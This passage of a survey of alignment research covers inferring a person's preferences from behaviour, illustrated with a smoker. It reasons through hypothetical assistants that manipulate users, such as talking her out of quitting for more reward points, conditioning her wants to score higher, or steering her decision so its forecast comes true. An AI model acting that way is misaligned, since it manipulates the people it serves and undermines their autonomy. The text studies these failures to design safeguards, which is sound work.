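| Cigarettes | Works against them at breakfast, pursues them in the evening | Bring her one at breakfast |
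| To do exactly what she does | Always pursues it | Leave her alone |
| To do the opposite of what she does | Always works against it | Obstruct everything she tries |
| Nothing | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | Have no reason to do anything |

Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the health explanation gives the cigarette explanation. If −p is the planner that produces, for any reward function, the policy p produces for its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The same reversal turns a perfectly rational person with reward R into a perfectly anti-rational one with reward −R. The smoker who wants to do exactly what she does has the sharpshooter's function, which assigns 1 to whatever action she takes.

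Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving simpler explanations a higher probability doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the smoker takes 1,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into "she wants to do exactly what she does". If this takes 20 extra bits, that explanation needs at most 1,020. A psychologist's account would have to specify how strong her craving is at each hour and how much it distorts her choices, so it might take 1,300. If every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the sharpshooter's function is at least 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the psychologist's account. Simplicity also can't separate the psychologist's account from its reverse, since they differ by little more than two minus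 signs.

The proof requires a programming language in which these conversions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the psychologist's account is one character long, but they would have to know the right account first. Adding running time to the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts of a person are more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people saw a pattern of choices in which someone takes a sure thing over a gamble, but takes the gamble in a scaled-down version of the same choice. They disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of the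 smoker's mistakes therefore contains information about its writer that isn't in the smoker's behaviour.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function could do her a lot of harm. Suppose helping her smoke is worth 1 to her and refusing is worth −1, or the reverse. An assistant that always helps could then do 2 points worse than the best choice. Deciding by coin toss would limit the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

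### Adding a model of how she thinks

The assistant can't learn what she wants just by asking her, because her policy includes everything she would say, and an anti-rational smoker who loves cigarettes would say that she wants to quit. The assistant can take her words at face value only if it assumes that she speaks roughly in line with what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Such assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions.

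Looking at how a person reaches a decision can narrow down what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she makes the same move. An observer could tell which she wants if they could see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when those chances are high or low.

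If an AI assistant could see that a smoker pictures her daughter's face, reaches to put the pack away and then stops thinking about it when a friend laughs, it would have reason to treat the cigarette as a lapse. But it would first have to know which activity in her brain represents her daughter. It would also have to decide whether the pull of her friend's company belongs to her reward function, which would mean she got what she wanted, or to her planner, which would mean she was distracted from it. Even a complete record of her thoughts wouldn't show which, because the pull would appear in it either way. So the assistant needs a model of her thinking that also specifies which parts count as wanting.

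*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an assistant could model people, as Griffiths and Lieder do, as making good use of limited mental resources. On this model, an anti-rational smoker is very unlikely, because working out the best option and then reliably choosing the worst would waste effort. The model also gives more weight to decisions that follow longer thought. If a smoker takes a cigarette within two seconds but refuses one after half an hour's reflection, the refusal counts for more.

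This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from her behaviour, and anyone who makes it has partly decided in advance which deliberation has authority. It would also give more weight to the conclusion of a smoker who spends an hour inventing excuses. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the approach and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

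### People who are still learning to get what they want

Even a rational person may choose badly while she finds out what her options are like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from watching such a person. The learner acts repeatedly and receives rewards from a fixed function R*, which she doesn't know at first. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards, and what it can infer depends on how she learns.

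One kind of learner has "no regret". If a* is the best action and aₜ is the one she takes at time t, her total loss after T steps is

T × R*(a*) − [R*(a₁) + R*(a₂) + … + R*(a_T)],

and this has to grow more slowly than T, so that her average loss shrinks to zero. Suppose the smoker is trying gum, lozenges and a nicotine spray in place of cigarettes, and mostly settles on gum. An assistant can do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she used last. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and she loses 8 in total over 100 evenings compared with always using gum, the assistant loses at most 9.

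But the assistant can't learn how much she likes the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who takes the same action every time. If she only ever uses gum, lozenges might be just as good for her or completely useless, and she has no regret in either case. However long the assistant watches, any guess it makes about lozenges will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases. It therefore can't tell whether lozenges would be a good substitute if the shop runs out of gum.

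The other kind of learner makes informative mistakes. At each step she has an estimate of the reward for each action, and she chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × her estimate for a). The number β measures how reliably she picks what seems best: at β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the action she rates highest. Her estimates get closer to R* over time. An observer can then recover the differences between all the rewards from how often she takes each action:

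R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(frequency of a / frequency of b).

If she uses gum on 60 evenings, lozenges on 30 and the spray on 10, and β = 1, then gum is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more to her than lozenges and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 more than the spray. Her early evenings, when she was still guessing, distort these figures, but they become a smaller share of the record as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough, although the guarantee is weak for options she rarely tries.

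The observer has to know β. If β were −1, the same record would mean that she likes the spray best and gum least, which is the anti-rational explanation again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rule out this explanation by requiring β to be at least zero, which shows how much a very mild normative assumption can achieve. They also note that their model doesn't capture the limits of human thinking, since the learner must eventually estimate her rewards perfectly.

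### People whose wants are changing

In this work, R* never changes. The smoker learns which product suits her, but what makes a product suit her stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the similar example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers.

Two women could each smoke for 50 evenings and then chew gum for 50, but for different reasons. The first wanted relief throughout and found out halfway that gum provides it. The second knew about gum from the start, but halfway through she began to care about being alive at 80. Their records are identical, but they would act differently in other circumstances. If someone had told them on the first evening how well gum works, the first would have switched at once and the second would have kept smoking. If gum stopped relieving them, the first would go back to cigarettes and the second would look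 for another substitute.

A method that assumes a fixed reward function treats the early cigarettes as mistakes in both cases. This is right for the first smoker, but the second made no mistake by the standards she had then. If what she wants keeps changing, there is no single reward function R* for the estimates to approach.

A defender of fixed reward functions could include the change in the description of the situation, so that a cigarette has one value before the smoker starts to care about old age and another afterwards. The theorems allow for many situations, but the observer learns about each from repeated visits. With a no-regret learner, the guarantee permits a loss of up to 1 per situation on top of her own losses. If every evening of deliberation counts as a new situation, it permits the maximum loss every evening and so guarantees nothing. The assistant also can't collect statistics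 on the smoker's change of mind, because she will probably be persuaded to care about old age only once.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the same distinction. When people change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, an assistant can't just aim at their better-informed preferences, because their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. It could serve their current preferences, but it might then have a reason to change them. It could also combine their past, present and future preferences, but someone would have to choose the weights.

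### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system's target should not be preferences at all. They regard a preference as the result of applying values such as health, honesty or beauty to one's options, and they propose modelling this process in three stages. The smoker evaluates a cigarette separately for relief, health and friendship, then weighs these evaluations against each other as the context requires, and then acts. The weighing stage may leave some options unranked, as when someone has to choose between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom.

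This model describes a deliberating person better than a single number does. But she does most of her deliberating in the weighing stage, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly leave the question of how that stage works to future research. As an explanation of her preferences, the model is therefore open to the relocation objection.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems be guided by normative standards suited to their social roles. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant accounts for its uncertainty about what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is better. It lets her values develop through reflection and exploration without manipulating her, and it refuses to harm others on her behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar,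 since people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what would be best for their own lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how serving a person's current instructions can go wrong. Suppose an assistant earns 2 points a day for carrying out "buy my cigarettes" and 1 point a day for "help me quit", because quitting is harder. Over a month it gets 60 points if she keeps smoking and 30 if she tries to stop, so it has a reason to talk her out of trying. They suggest giving the assistant preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of instructions. It would then try to carry out each instruction well but would have no preference about which one she gives. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

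Under a role-based standard, an assistant doesn't have to discover what the smoker really wants before she has decided. A good doctor can treat an undecided patient well without knowing what she will conclude, and people may agree on what good treatment is even if they disagree about smoking. But if the smoker asks the assistant in the morning to hide her cigarettes and at midnight to give them back, the standard has to specify which request counts. It also has to define "manipulate". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such decisions to society. The relocation objection therefore applies here too, since the question of which deliberation has authority moves from the smoker's utility function to a public standard. The move has some value, because people can debate and revise a public standard without having to claim that it explains her preferences.

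### Limits on changing the user

An assistant that talks to the smoker every day will influence what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show how an assistant could come to favour doing this on purpose. Suppose it scores 10 on satisfying her present wants if it leaves her alone. If it conditions her to love humming above everything else, it scores 100 on her new wants, because humming is so easy, and 9.5 on her original ones. If the assistant thinks there is even a 1% chance that the new wants would be the ones that count, its expected score from conditioning her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405, which is more than 10.

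Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to limit such influence directly. They treat a person's preferences as part of the changing state of the world, with layers for short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Her beliefs are part of the state too. An AI system's actions, and the way it presents information, affect all of these. It tries to improve her well-being over time, but only within five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

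- Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences should not come into too much conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction.
- Bounded influence: the system should not change her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

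Although the name suggests the smoker's own higher-order preferences, these are constraints that designers impose on the system.

To apply bounded influence, designers compare her expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. They add up the gaps over time and require the total to stay below a limit. Suppose the preference in question is the weight she gives to her health, from 0 to 1. Without any help it would stay at 0.3, and a good doctor would raise it steadily. An assistant plans three weekly conversations:

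| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Assistant's total gap from this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | – |
| No help | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Good doctor | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10 |

If the limit is 0.4, the plan breaks the rule when the baseline is no help and satisfies it when the baseline is a good doctor. With the doctor as the baseline, leaving her alone would break the rule, because the gap would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The baseline therefore determines whether the conversations or leaving her alone counts as undue influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting and that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for cases such as addiction.

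The other constraints depend on similar choices. Reflective endorsement uses the preferences the smoker has at the end of the period, so it would be met even if the assistant had talked her into loving cigarettes. She could achieve inner coherence by giving up her wish to quit, as Stanovich's John might. Epistemic integrity would forbid the assistant from lying to her about cancer but allow it to choose which of two accurate arguments she hears first.

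According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid these choices by approving a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every preference they might have. Almost any help with quitting would fail this test, because the smoker who still loves cigarettes would object. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to lead to inaction in most real situations.

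Their framework leaves open how to divide preferences into layers, measure the distance between preferences, and estimate errors in belief, as well as how much change to tolerate and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone makes further normative commitments. The relocation objection therefore applies in full, because the judgement about which changes are acceptable has moved into the limits and the baseline. The framework includes something like a law of motion for preferences, which could explain how she changes, but researchers still have to learn that law from evidence.

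### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) itself makes a version of the relocation objection. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preference-based theories by excluding choices made under addiction, assuming full information, or adding preferences about preferences. The paper replies that the theory of preferences doesn't determine what counts as full information or which conditions to exclude, so each repair brings in a judgement about value from outside the theory.

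Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which build some of these judgements into the form of the model. A thick model might accept something as a value only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else, or only if it grew out of dealing with real moral situations. The model might also require a value to improve on an earlier one, for example by correcting an oversight. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. They want to use such models in companies, markets and governments as well as in individual assistants, because institutions can turn a user's wish for connection into a target for daily active users.

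The main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when making a good choice. Some people who first answered from the Bible ended up describing chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation has become wiser, and an algorithm combines their judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

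This is encouraging evidence that people will accept the method, but it doesn't show that the interviews found values people already had. Talking with a language model is a form of deliberation and could create the values recorded in the interviews, which is why Armstrong prefers brief questions. An independent test would be whether the values predict what people choose months later in cases they never discussed.

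For the smoker, the interview might produce "moments when a friend and I talk without hurrying". It would probably leave out her craving, which she wouldn't describe as part of living well. An assistant could then look for unhurried evenings that don't involve cigarettes. Knowing this value is more useful than knowing that she ranks cigarettes above gum, because it suggests options she has never considered. But the method's definition of a value excludes her craving from the start. Anyone who thinks a craving can belong to a person without her approval, as Sayre-McCord and Smith do, would reject that definition. The method also relies on participants' judgements of what is wiser without explaining how they make them. So the relocation objection applies to thick models too, although their supporters openly intend to take a position in advance. Edelman and colleagues say that the approach is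 still mostly theoretical and that one of its open problems is distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation.

### Utility functions with uncertainty

If every proposal needs outside judgements, a defender of utility functions can argue for keeping them because they are the most precise tool available. On this view, the danger comes from maximising one fixed function as if it were certainly correct. An assistant could instead assign probabilities to many possible functions and record how much deliberation each one reflects.

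In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model an assistant that can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then allows the plan or switches the assistant off. They prove that the assistant will always remain under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it will do so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility function.

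Suppose the assistant is considering throwing away the smoker's cigarettes. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 5 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −4. For simplicity, suppose also that if it asks her, she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Its expected results are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) = 1.4.
- Asking her: 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−4) = 2.08.

The assistant therefore asks. If it replaced its uncertainty with the single estimate of 1.4, it would value asking at only 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 and would throw the cigarettes away instead. It would also act without asking if it were 95% sure that the plan was worth 5, because it would then expect 4.55 from acting and 3.76 from asking. None of the other proposals specifies as exactly when an assistant should consult someone.

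Benavoli and colleagues also represent people who can't rank their options, by giving each person several utility functions. If the smoker has one for relief and another for health, a cigarette may score higher on the first and gum on the second, so the assistant treats them as incomparable. But gum may score higher than a stale lozenge on both, so the assistant can still rule out the lozenge. If researchers force her to choose between incomparable options, she may pick at random and reverse herself later. An assistant with only one function for her would mistake her indecision for error.

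Uncertainty doesn't remove the need for assumptions, however. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the assistant starts with suitable probabilities for her possible utility functions and knows how her mistakes are distributed. Observation can't correct every bad starting point. The health explanation and its reverse predict exactly the same behaviour, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities never changes:

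P(health | behaviour) / P(cigarettes | behaviour) = P(health) / P(cigarettes).

An assistant that begins by considering them equally likely will still do so after watching her for 50 years.

If she is still deliberating, the 60% may not describe what she values, because there may not yet be a fact about that. The assistant could treat the number as a forecast of what she will conclude, but its own behaviour affects her conclusion. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will decide to quit if the assistant stays quiet, and a 90% chance if it raises the health argument first. If it is rewarded for having prepared for whatever she decides, it does best by raising the argument and preparing for her to quit, because this makes its forecast more likely to be correct. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify how it should behave while she makes up her mind, and they can't derive that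 from her utility function because she hasn't settled on one yet.
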